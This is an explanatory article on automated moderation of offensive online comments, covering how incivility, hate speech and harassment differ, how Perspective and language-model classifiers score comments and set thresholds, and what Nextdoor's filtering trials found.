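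The distinction between impolite style and intolerant substance is difficult to automate. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* presents 13,000 American political tweets that people labelled separately for each. It tested leading classifiers and found the task hard, since it often requires understanding meaning and social context.

### Five test comments

The definitions come apart most clearly over particular comments. These five are invented:

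1. A friend writes to Maria after following her video: "Holy shit, it works, you clever bastard!"
2. A cyclist writes to a city official: "You closed the only safe bike lane in town, you gutless idiot. Two people have been hit since."
3. A resident writes in a thread about the town council: "With respect, I think Muslims should not be allowed to speak at council meetings."
4. A woman writes on her own page: "Last night a stranger sent me this: 'Shut up, you ugly cow.' Please stop."
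5. A man writes to a journalist who has received several hundred similar replies that day: "Still talking, are we?"

| Comment | Offence | Incivility | Personal attack | Hate speech | Intolerance | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | Unlikely in Maria, possible in others | Only if all swearing counts | No | No | No | No |
| Insult to an official | Likely | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not by itself |
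| Polite call to exclude | Likely, especially in Muslims | No | No | Depends on the definition | Yes | Not by itself |
| Quoted abuse | Possible, at the quoted words | No | No, but it quotes one | No | No | No, but it may be evidence of some |
| Mild jibe among hundreds | Likely in the journalist, unlikely in others | Barely | Borderline | No | No | Yes, as part of the pattern |

Definitions based on vocabulary can misclassify friendly comments. Papacharissi's list of impolite features includes vulgarity, so the coders would probably have marked a friend's vulgar praise as impolite.

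The comment insulting the official also gives a reason for the criticism. Without "you gutless idiot", it would be an ordinary complaint about road safety. If the official counts as a public figure, Meta's rules would probably allow the comment.

The call to exclude Muslims is politely worded, but it is intolerant because it would deny a group the right to speak. It counts as hate speech only under a definition that doesn't require an expression of hatred. Platforms might well leave it up. Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, observe that platforms tend to moderate hateful or threatening speech, while discrimination often falls outside their rules.

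When a victim quotes abuse they have received, a program that responds only to the words may treat them as the attacker. Hartmann and colleagues report a similar error, in which software has labelled counterspeech (comments that argue against hate) as hateful.

Only the notion of harassment explains what is wrong with the jibe. It might also count as a personal attack under the Reddit labelling rule, because it ignores what the journalist said, but the journalist's main problem is the number of replies. A check that examines one comment at a time cannot measure that number. A platform could count the replies or limit who may send them. If it deleted this comment for its wording, the man could fairly object that the wording was harmless.

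### What a toxicity score predicts

Jigsaw's Perspective service scores comments for toxicity, a category that overlaps with several of these notions. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". This definition combines incivility, which concerns manner, with a prediction about what readers will do. Perspective also scores several narrower attributes. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave raters definitions of four of them, and three of the four fit at least one of the test comments.

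| Attribute | Definition | Test comments that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | An insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group | The insult to the official; the quoted abuse, if quotations count; perhaps the jibe |
| Identity attack | A negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity | The call to exclude Muslims |
| Profanity | Swear words, curse words or other obscene language | The friendly swearing |
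| Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group | None |

These categories are broader than their names suggest. Taken literally, the definition of an insult covers "The mayor has handled this badly", because it is a negative comment towards a person. The definition of profanity does not depend on the speaker's intention, though Perspective has another model that is much less sensitive to positive uses of curse words, according to documentation for the *perspective package*, a programming tool. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never explained how the attributes relate to one another or to toxicity as a whole.

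What the Perspective API scores is, in its own words, the "perceived impact" of a text.

Jigsaw's documentation, quoted on GitHub, explains the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute. A copy of the documentation on modsys illustrates the highest scores with comments that nine people in ten would consider toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that a score of 0.9 measures how many people agree, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, which is not true of any real comment section.

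They also found that the published definition differs from the instructions Jigsaw gave its raters. By the definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but raters could call a comment toxic if it was either. If everyone under Maria's video laughs at Dan's rude remark and stays, the remark isn't toxic by the definition, yet a rater could still have labelled a similar one toxic.

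If Dan is accused of breaking a rule, he can argue that he didn't write what it prohibits, but he can't argue in the same way with an estimate that most people would find him rude. Somebody also has to turn the estimate into a decision. In the second trial reported in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Nextdoor hid content only from a toxicity score of 0.70, although the researchers counted members' own comments as offensive from 0.60. A comment that scored 0.65 would therefore count as offensive in the study but would not be hidden.

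### How people label comments

Such forecasts begin with human judgements. Perspective grew out of a project in which Wulczyn and colleagues paid online workers to judge 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten people judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They could answer that it attacked the recipient, attacked a third party, only reported or quoted an attack, made another kind of attack, or contained no attack.

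Personal attacks are rare in Wikipedia comments. Researchers took a random sample of 37,611 comments, and most raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of them. To get more examples, the researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Of these, 16.9% counted as attacks.

Wulczyn and colleagues could have used the answer about quotations to distinguish a victim who repeats an insult from the person who wrote it. They recorded the answer but did not use it in their study, so a comment like the woman's complaint about the stranger may have entered the training data as an attack. They had also tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Choosing a question this way makes labels more consistent without ensuring that the question matches any platform's rule.

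Raters still disagreed a good deal and were unanimous on fewer than half of the comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.45. Other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour had similar results.

Simple percentages can hide such disagreement. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, two raters gave the same label to 96 of 100 comments, which sounds nearly perfect. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.69. Its formula is

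κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each label seven of 100 comments as attacks and agree on 96 of the 100. Because attacks are rare, the raters would agree on about 87% of the comments by chance, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.96 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.69. At least one rater saw an attack in nine comments, but both saw one in only five of those. Nearly all their agreement was on comments that nobody would have considered removing.

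Goyal and colleagues examined whether disagreement depends on who the raters are. They recruited three separate groups of Americans aged 18 to 35, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two thirds of these comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people.

Raters placed each comment on a four-point toxicity scale. The African American group's average differed from the comparison group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ group's on 12.5%. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with roughly half of those on which the averages matched. The raters' identity cannot explain all of these differences, since the averages of two groups of five people from the same population would also sometimes differ by a point.

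LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the comparison group to apply every label. African American raters were more likely to see threats, identity attacks and profanity but less likely to see insults, and their toxicity ratings did not differ significantly overall. These differences were small, but recruitment may have reduced them. Raters had to match Jigsaw's answers to at least 75% of the screening questions, which probably excluded people with very different ideas of toxicity. However, the questions avoided ambiguous examples about the groups in the study.

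### What a correct label can mean

Some disagreement among raters is error. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had people relabel 1,983 posts from a Jigsaw dataset and mark the words that made a post inappropriate. They found that five raters per post were enough to help distinguish real disagreement from mistakes and inconsistency. If four raters underline "moron" in Dan's comment and the fifth underlines nothing, the fifth may have overlooked it. But if three call the comment banter, reading it more carefully won't change their minds.

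Missing context causes disagreement too. A study summarised in Jigsaw's *Research* found that a significant share of labels could change when raters did not see the surrounding conversation. Knowing that a commenter was the target's brother, for example, would settle some disputes but not all, because people who know all the facts can still differ over how siblings should talk to each other in public.

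When raters disagree about a comment, the usual solution is to use the majority's label. If six of ten raters call a comment an attack, that label is treated as correct, and a classifier that predicts it agrees with six raters and disagrees with four. No classifier could do better on that comment, since the opposite label would disagree with six.

Wulczyn and colleagues also trained models on the share of votes each comment received, so that a comment with seven votes out of ten was labelled 0.7 rather than 1. These models predicted even the majority's verdict better than models trained on labels of 0 or 1. Jigsaw later released individual raters' judgements on another set of comments so that others could build models that predict, for example, a 70% likelihood that someone will find a comment toxic, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains.

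The share of raters who find a comment toxic is more informative than a majority vote, but it can still obscure who disagrees. Suppose two of ten raters are gay, and only those two find a joke about gay people toxic. The label is 0.2, the same as if two random raters had found it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want any replacement for Perspective to report systematic disagreement by raters' identity and by the group a comment targets, rather than average it away. They also want scores to reflect how much people agree, not how confident a model is.

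A platform can write a detailed rule and train raters to apply it, rather than poll people's feelings. A label is then correct if it follows the rule, even if the rater dislikes the result. This gives "error" a clearer meaning, but people can still dispute the choices of whoever wrote the rule. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma make those choices explicit by taking a written policy as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as harmful.

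A filter that serves one person can use that person's judgement as the standard. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning general classifiers such as Perspective to individuals could improve their accuracy by 86% on average. For a filter on Maria's own channel, the correct label could be the one she would have chosen. This standard does not work when a platform deletes a comment for everyone, because the comment also disappears for people who would have kept it.

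## How a comment gets a score and a score becomes a decision

Once a platform has decided whose judgement counts as correct, it needs software to reproduce that judgement for comments nobody has labelled. The software can be a trained classifier or a large language model that works from the written rule.

### Training a classifier

Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia is old, but simple enough to follow step by step. They trained it on three fifths of their labelled comments, used another fifth to compare versions of the model, and kept the last fifth for testing. Testing on separate comments matters because a model can do well on its training comments just by fitting their quirks.

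The program turns each comment into numbers by counting short sequences called n-grams. These can be words, such as "moron" and "delete your", or runs of characters, such as "mor" and "ron". Character sequences worked better in every comparison. Wulczyn and colleagues suspect this is because unusual spellings affect character sequences less. For example, "morron" is a different word from "moron" but still contains "mor" and "ron".

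In the simplest model they tried, logistic regression, each sequence has a weight. The program adds the weights of the sequences it finds to a starting value, and a formula converts the sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Suppose the starting value is −3, "moron" has a weight of 3.6, "only a" has 0.5, "delete your" has 0.7, and the rest of Dan's comment has no weight. (These numbers are invented.) Then z is 1.8 and the score is 0.86. With the same weights, "I'm such a moron for not trying this sooner" scores 0.65, because the model adds up the weights of words and phrases without representing who is calling whom a moron.

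Training sets the weights. The program scores some training comments, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many times. Wulczyn and colleagues measured the gap with a standard formula called cross-entropy. For a comment with label y and score p, it is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If nine of ten raters called Dan's comment an attack, y is 0.9. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.47 and a score of 0.6 gives 0.55. The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the score is also 0.9.

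Newer classifiers apply the same principle with much more elaborate models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that reads a comment as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and combines them into blocks of up to four. It therefore needs no fixed vocabulary and can handle many languages. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then processes each block in relation to the others, so word order can affect the score. The researchers first trained the model to fill in gaps in ordinary text, half of it from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and then trained it on 38 million labelled records. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment may have no effect on the score. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective's documentation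 omits this limit.

Labelling comments takes a lot of work. The annotator for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* labelled about 600 an hour. At that rate, one person would need some 1,900 hours, about a working year, to make the more than 1.1 million judgements behind the Wikipedia classifier. Even compact moderation models often need over a million labelled examples, according to *LionGuard 2* (2025). It recommends building a light classifier on top of embeddings, which are numerical representations of text from an already trained model.

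A classifier can also measure something other than what its makers intended. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) planned to move nuanced posts up people's feeds, but dropped its nuance classifier because it "ended up mostly picking up on comment length". It also dropped a profanity classifier for flagging too much constructive content.

### What the number means

The meaning of a score depends on the labels used to train the model. When Wulczyn and colleagues trained a model on majority verdicts, a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance that most raters would see an attack, but when they trained it on shares of votes, the same score meant that seven raters in ten would see one. If it is certain that exactly six raters in ten will object to a comment, the ideal score is 1 with majority verdicts and 0.6 with shares of votes.

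Both readings also require the model to be calibrated, which means that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are attacks. Engineers can check this by labelling new comments, grouping them by score and counting the attacks in each group. If only 40% of the comments scored around 0.8 are attacks, they can convert 0.8 to 0.4.

Such a correction does not improve the model's ability to tell attacks from other comments. A common measure of that ability is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable comment. The Wikipedia classifier's AUC was about 0.97. By this measure, it predicted the majority verdict of ten raters better than the pooled judgements of three other raters did. But a model with an excellent AUC can still be badly calibrated, because halving every score would leave the AUC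 unchanged.

Calibration also depends on how common toxic comments are. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a test set in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 90% of the comments that score 0.9 in such a set are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a comment section where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so only about 8% of the comments that score 0.9 would be toxic.

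### Precision, recall and the cost of a threshold

Two measures describe a filter's errors once it has a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the filter flags. Suppose people write 1,000,000 comments, of which 10,000 are attacks, roughly the share on Wikipedia. A filter catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other comments. Raising the threshold, so that a comment needs a higher score to be flagged, lowers these rates to 50% and 0.1%.

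| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Attacks missed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| All comments flagged | 17,900 | 5,990 |
| Precision | 45% | 83% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.4% |

At the lower threshold, the filter wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 acceptable comments, so most of the comments it flags are acceptable. If half of all comments were attacks, the same filter would have a precision of almost 99%. A test on a balanced set of examples can therefore make a filter look much better than it will be in a real comment section.

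Accuracy, the share of all comments that the filter treats correctly, is even less informative. A program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the filter with the lower threshold. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, warns that a platform could tell a legislator that its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall.

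Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one wrongly flags 8,910 fewer acceptable comments but misses another 3,000 attacks. That is an improvement only if missing an attack is less than about three times as bad as wrongly flagging a comment. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given classifier, a person has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other.

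With a calibrated score, the choice has a simple form. Let p be the probability that a comment is an attack, M the harm of missing an attack and F the harm of acting against an acceptable comment. Leaving the comment up has an expected cost of p × M, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold should be 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.8 if a wrongful action is four times as bad as a missed attack, and 0.2 if it is a quarter as bad. If the software is wrong, deleting Dan's comment and warning him does more damage than putting the comment in a reviewer's queue, so deletion should require a higher score. The formula fails when scores are uncalibrated, and the platform still has to decide what M and F are.

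Researchers who want to count attacks need an accurate total, even if some comments are misclassified. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore set their threshold at 0.425, where the number of comments wrongly flagged matched the number of attacks missed. Precision and recall were both 63%, so the estimated total was about right even though more than a third of the flagged comments weren't attacks. If Wikipedia had used this threshold to delete comments, it would have wrongly deleted those comments.

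### Thresholds in use

People have set very different thresholds for the same Perspective toxicity score. Nextdoor used 0.70 in the second trial reported in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. The comment software described in the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the website chooses another value. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of the advice Reddit users give about abuse that involves technology, counted comments above 0.5 as toxic because earlier work had done so. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a field experiment on reducing people's exposure to harmful posts, used a threshold of only 0.2, at which the tool identified the truly toxic posts in the study's material with high accuracy.

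Some of these differences between thresholds are sensible. A website that rejects comments should be more cautious than a researcher who only counts them, and a tool may give lower scores to one kind of material than to another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A threshold of 0.7 would catch only the English insult. But Hartmann and colleagues also found that researchers often chose thresholds study by study without reporting their reasons, or even the thresholds themselves.

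Scores from different tools are not comparable without further testing. For their browser-extension study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid content that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They chose 0.3 to capture content that three in ten annotators would call toxic. That threshold looks much stricter than Nextdoor's rule, but nobody can tell how much more the extension would have hidden on Nextdoor without running both tools on the same comments.

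Facebook has used two thresholds on one score to enforce its policy on violence and incitement in comments, according to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022). It hid a comment that scored above the first threshold. If the score was also above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. User reports could still lead to the removal of a comment below a threshold, and other systems could exempt one above it.

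Meta announced in January 2025 that it would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content. If the filters otherwise stay the same, this change reduces wrongful removals but increases missed violations. Kayyali adds that platforms have used hate speech classifiers in a similar way, sending content to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and removing it automatically only at a very high one.

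### Giving a language model the rule

A trained classifier never receives the safety policy as input (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), but a large language model can.

Suppose Maria starts a cycling forum with this rule: "Remove insults aimed at another member. Leave criticism of their methods, friendly swearing, and abuse that someone quotes in order to complain about it." For each new comment, a program sends the model the rule, the comment and an instruction to answer "remove" or "leave". The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program can take the likelier answer, or it can use the probability of "remove" as a score and remove the comment if that score passes a threshold. If Maria decides to ban swearing, she edits the rule.

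OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models, works from a written policy in this way and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained an earlier internal version by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. A developer can inspect the reasoning to see where a policy is unclear. However, OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that do not reflect the policy. If a platform sent Dan this reasoning to explain a removal, it might give him a reason that is not in its rules.

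Some newer models fall between a classifier and a chatbot. They accept a written rule but can return only one of the listed answers, along with a number. Paschalides and colleagues call them structured decision models, and Mazzoni and Failla call them System One Models. Both groups tested two such models, Jev and Laya, in October 2026.

### Classifiers and language models compared

*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared the approaches on four English hate speech datasets using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for other texts, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

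DistilBERT, a small model trained separately on three of the datasets, scored 0.80 to 0.82 on new texts from the dataset it was trained on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had no such training, beat DistilBERT on texts that people had written to fool classifiers, scoring 0.90. It did worse than DistilBERT on posts from Twitter and Gab, where it scored 0.78, and on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, where it scored 0.68. OpenAI likewise says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

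But DistilBERT's advantage depended on the right training data. The version trained on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter fell to 0.27 on a set of invented test sentences, on which GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98. The drop isn't all due to the model, because the datasets differ in their definitions, sources and raters. Still, a forum with no labelled comments of its own would take a considerable risk by using a classifier trained elsewhere.

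Language models should have their clearest advantage when a platform changes its rules. The platform would have to relabel examples and retrain a classifier, but it can give a language model the new written policy immediately. Whether the model then follows that policy is less certain. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models, though not the two from OpenAI, with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the human labels in eight of 28 comparisons and reduced it in eight. For CoPE, a model built to apply any written policy (*CoPE*, 2025), agreement fell on three of the four datasets.

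Human labels are an imperfect test of whether a model follows a definition, because the raters may not have followed it either. A model that applied the definition faithfully would then score lower. Still, the result shows that a platform shouldn't assume a new rule works just because the model accepts it.

The same experiment raises doubts about consistency. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the structured decision models' verdicts. In one case, almost one verdict in five changed while the overall score moved by less than a point, because corrections and new mistakes nearly balanced. An engineer looking only at the overall score would have seen little change, but many commenters would have received a different decision. A fixed classifier normally gives the same text the same score, though a new version may not.

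Applying several rules at once gives more opportunities for error. OpenAI gave its models several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general model, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. If errors were independent, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

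Language models also differ in which errors they make. On the posts from Twitter and Gab, GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful ones, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. GPT-6 Sol found 78%, with a precision of 64%. An earlier comparison for advertisers, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), found a similar split between Google's Gemini models, which favoured recall, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which favoured precision. In that study, professional reviewers were more accurate than any of the models, especially in complex cases. A platform that replaces one language model with another may therefore change its balance of errors even if it keeps the same rule and threshold.

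Language models are good at using context, provided that someone supplies it. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the author's history and the surrounding discussion so that anyone could test their classifier by typing in a sentence. Perspective also scores a text in isolation. A language model can take the whole thread, and a note that Dan is Maria's brother, without retraining. But if the platform sends it only Dan's comment, it has no more context than a classifier does. CyberWell, a charity that works against online antisemitism, still described context as a key challenge in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, its October 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions.

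Past decisions are another kind of context. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, had a program look up the five most similar earlier cases and add them to the input. This generally helped Jev pick the right rule, but it helped Laya less reliably and often only changed how many comments that model flagged. Using past decisions may also preserve the mistakes of earlier moderators. In several tests, Jev's stated confidence was useful for deciding which cases to send to a person, but it was not consistently calibrated.

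Looking up relevant rules can help even more. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), this raised a model's accuracy at sorting content into detailed moderation categories from 46.7% to 82.1%. The share of harmless content wrongly flagged rose slightly, from 6.4% to 7.1%. At that rate, the million comments in the invented example would produce about 70,000 wrongful flags, seven times the number of attacks.

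Cost and speed still favour small models. Paschalides and colleagues measured both on the invented test sentences:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Typical time per text | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.70 | 0.05 seconds | Run on the researchers' own server |
| Jev | 0.96 | 0.34 seconds | $0.033 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.84 seconds | $0.120 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.98 | 1.43 seconds | $1.177 |

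At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. At these prices, that many requests would cost about $16,500 a day with Jev and $590,000 with GPT-6 Sol. A delay of more than a second may not matter for a comment in a review queue, but it does if the software must decide before the comment appears. Coral's plug-in waits 0.3 seconds for a score by default, then skips the check. Perspective met that limit, taking about 0.1 seconds. Of the models in the table, only Laya typically would.

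Platforms can save money by combining the two approaches. For some kinds of content, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select what its reasoning model should examine. In the invented example, the filter with the lower threshold would pass on 17,900 comments. Running GPT-6 Sol on those would cost about $21, compared with $1,177 for the full million, and the model might clear most of the 9,900 acceptable ones. But it would never receive the 2,000 attacks that the first filter missed. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which moderation rules change, also suggests that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic without the cost and delay of the largest ones.

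People also disguise abuse to get past both kinds of filter, so a test on ordinary comments may overstate how well a filter works against determined abusers.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and many websites and researchers will have to choose a replacement. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February and is not offering direct help with migration. In April 2026, Hartmann and colleagues criticized how much research had come to depend on the service, finding 241 papers that used or studied it. Three of their objections affect how to interpret the evidence on filtering.

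Jigsaw changed the model without announcing every update or letting users keep an old version. When other researchers rescored a collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the text was the same. Updates were justified, since slurs and slang change. But a website with a threshold of 0.8 could have started publishing different comments without altering any setting, and a researcher who compared scores from two years might have wrongly concluded that people were posting fewer toxic comments.

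Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers used a score based on one company's concept of toxicity to study hate speech and political incivility, often without noting that it was not designed to measure either. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

Their third objection is that developers often used Perspective both to label the data they trained models on and to grade those models. Suppose Perspective wrongly gives "it works, you clever bastard" a high score. A new filter trained on its scores will flag the comment too, and a test based on the same scores will count this as correct. A more accurate filter that left the comment alone would be marked wrong.

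This problem also affects experiments on filtering. In its second trial, Nextdoor used Perspective both to select what to hide and to count the offensive content that members saw and wrote. Any abuse that Perspective missed would have been neither hidden nor counted. The researchers partly guarded against this by also counting content that other members reported.

Perspective's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because Jigsaw published more about it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, though still very poorly. They also find no adequate replacement. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing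 the model's name, which would repeat the first problem. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for future comparison.

Some websites are turning to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the forum software Discourse, one user responded to the closure by asking whether to switch to them, and another recommended Discourse's own AI tools. A forum that switches can't simply keep its old threshold, because a threshold of 0.8 may catch far more or far fewer comments with the new model. It would have to label a sample of its own comments, run the new model on them, and count how many it wrongly flags and how many it misses before letting the model remove anything.

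## Hiding offensive content: what changes and what does not

Instagram and TikTok hoped that, by hiding insults, their filters would encourage people to take part more and treat one another better. Researchers can test this by hiding offensive content from randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. Two very large trials found almost no change in behaviour. In a much smaller experiment, people wrote milder posts but also spent less time on some of the platforms.

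### Two trials on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros report both large trials, each with 100,000 Nextdoor members, in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*.

The first trial began in August 2022 and covered comments under posts. The filter hid a comment only if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. American members entered the trial when they opened a thread that contained such a comment. The filter hid the comment for half of them, and the other half saw the full thread. Members with the filter could switch from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments", but did so less than 1% of the time when the switch appeared. Either few members wanted to see the hidden comments or few noticed the switch.

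Over the next 30 days, members with the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than members without it. The reduction was small because the filter acted only after a report, and by then many people had already read the comment. In the slowest 2% of cases, the filter took more than a week to act.

The second trial, which began on 28 November 2023, removed this delay. Software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members had written them, and the filter hid anything with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.70 from the newsfeed. It also held back notifications about such posts and hid such comments when a member expanded a discussion. The trial covered English-language members in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. Over 60 days, members with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts and 70% fewer offensive comments.

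Grüning and Katsaros also looked for effects on other measures. In the first trial they compared eleven, including visits, views of posts and ads, comments written, reactions given, and offensive comments written, and none changed significantly. In the second trial, twelve of thirteen did not change. The exception was the average toxicity of the comments that members viewed, which fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it. Removing the most toxic comments should lower this average even if members behave no differently. The results were similar in longer follow-ups, of up to 113 days in the first trial and 200 days for part of the second.

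Nextdoor members with the filter visited as often and saw as many ads as those without it, so Grüning and Katsaros suggest that hiding offensive content may carry little risk for a company. But the filter did not bring the livelier discussion or better manners that platforms promise.

Nextdoor designed and built both filters and supplied anonymized data. The two researchers took no payment or shares from the company and kept control of the analysis and the decision to publish. Nextdoor checked the manuscript for factual errors about the platform and for confidential information. The data and code are public. The researchers acknowledge that most of their measures capture how much members did rather than how well they talked to each other, and that new members, who are less used to insults, might respond differently.

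### Whether the second filter was really stronger

Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out the most obvious explanation for the first result, that the filter had removed too little to matter. The reduction rose from 12% in the first trial to 95% in the second, and behaviour still did not change. But there was very little to remove in the second trial, so even a 95% reduction was small in absolute terms.

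| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | 60 days |
| Offensive posts seen per member, without and with the filter | Not reported | 0.085 and 0.004 |
| Offensive comments seen per member, without and with the filter | 2.354 and 2.070 | 0.237 and 0.071 |
| Offensive items removed per member | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Offensive items removed per member in 30 days | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The second filter therefore spared each member about a quarter of an item in two months, and the first spared each member slightly more in one month. Adjusting for small differences between the groups before the trials raises the first filter's figure to 0.33 and lowers the second's to 0.24.

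This reading assumes that the averages are totals for the whole period. An appendix describes one of them as a daily figure, but that cannot be right. Members in the second trial averaged about 12 sessions. In a subsample of 40,000, more than two thirds had not visited Nextdoor in the month before the trial, so the average member can hardly have opened it 12 times a day.

The first trial used members' reports to identify offensive comments, while the second used Perspective's scores. A neighbour might report a cutting remark about someone's divorce that contains no rude word, whereas Perspective might flag a cheerful post full of swearing. A quarter of an item in one trial is therefore not strictly comparable with a quarter of an item in the other. Members also entered the trials differently. Everyone in the first had just opened a thread with a comment that the filter could hide, whereas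 members entered the second simply by visiting the site. Even with these differences, the claim that the second trial tested a much stronger treatment does not hold. Its filter was more thorough, but its members had less offensive content to be protected from.

Only 2,828 members of the subsample, or 7%, had seen any offensive post or comment in the month before the trial. The filter probably hid nothing from most of the others. If it changed the behaviour of that 7% by 0.1 standard deviations (the usual unit for how much people differ from one another), the average change across the whole subsample would be 0.007. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect effects down to 0.02, so they would probably have missed it. They also analysed the 2,828 separately and found no change in their behaviour, but by the same standard they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12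 or more in a group of that size.

Offensive writing was rarer still, at about one comment per 500 people over two months in the second trial. Because most members wrote none, the counts varied so much relative to the average that 0.02 standard deviations is roughly half the average. If the filter had cut offensive comments by a quarter, the trial would probably not have detected it. The first trial had the same problem. Both trials were more precise for visits. The first could reliably detect a change of about 3%, and the second a change of about 7%.

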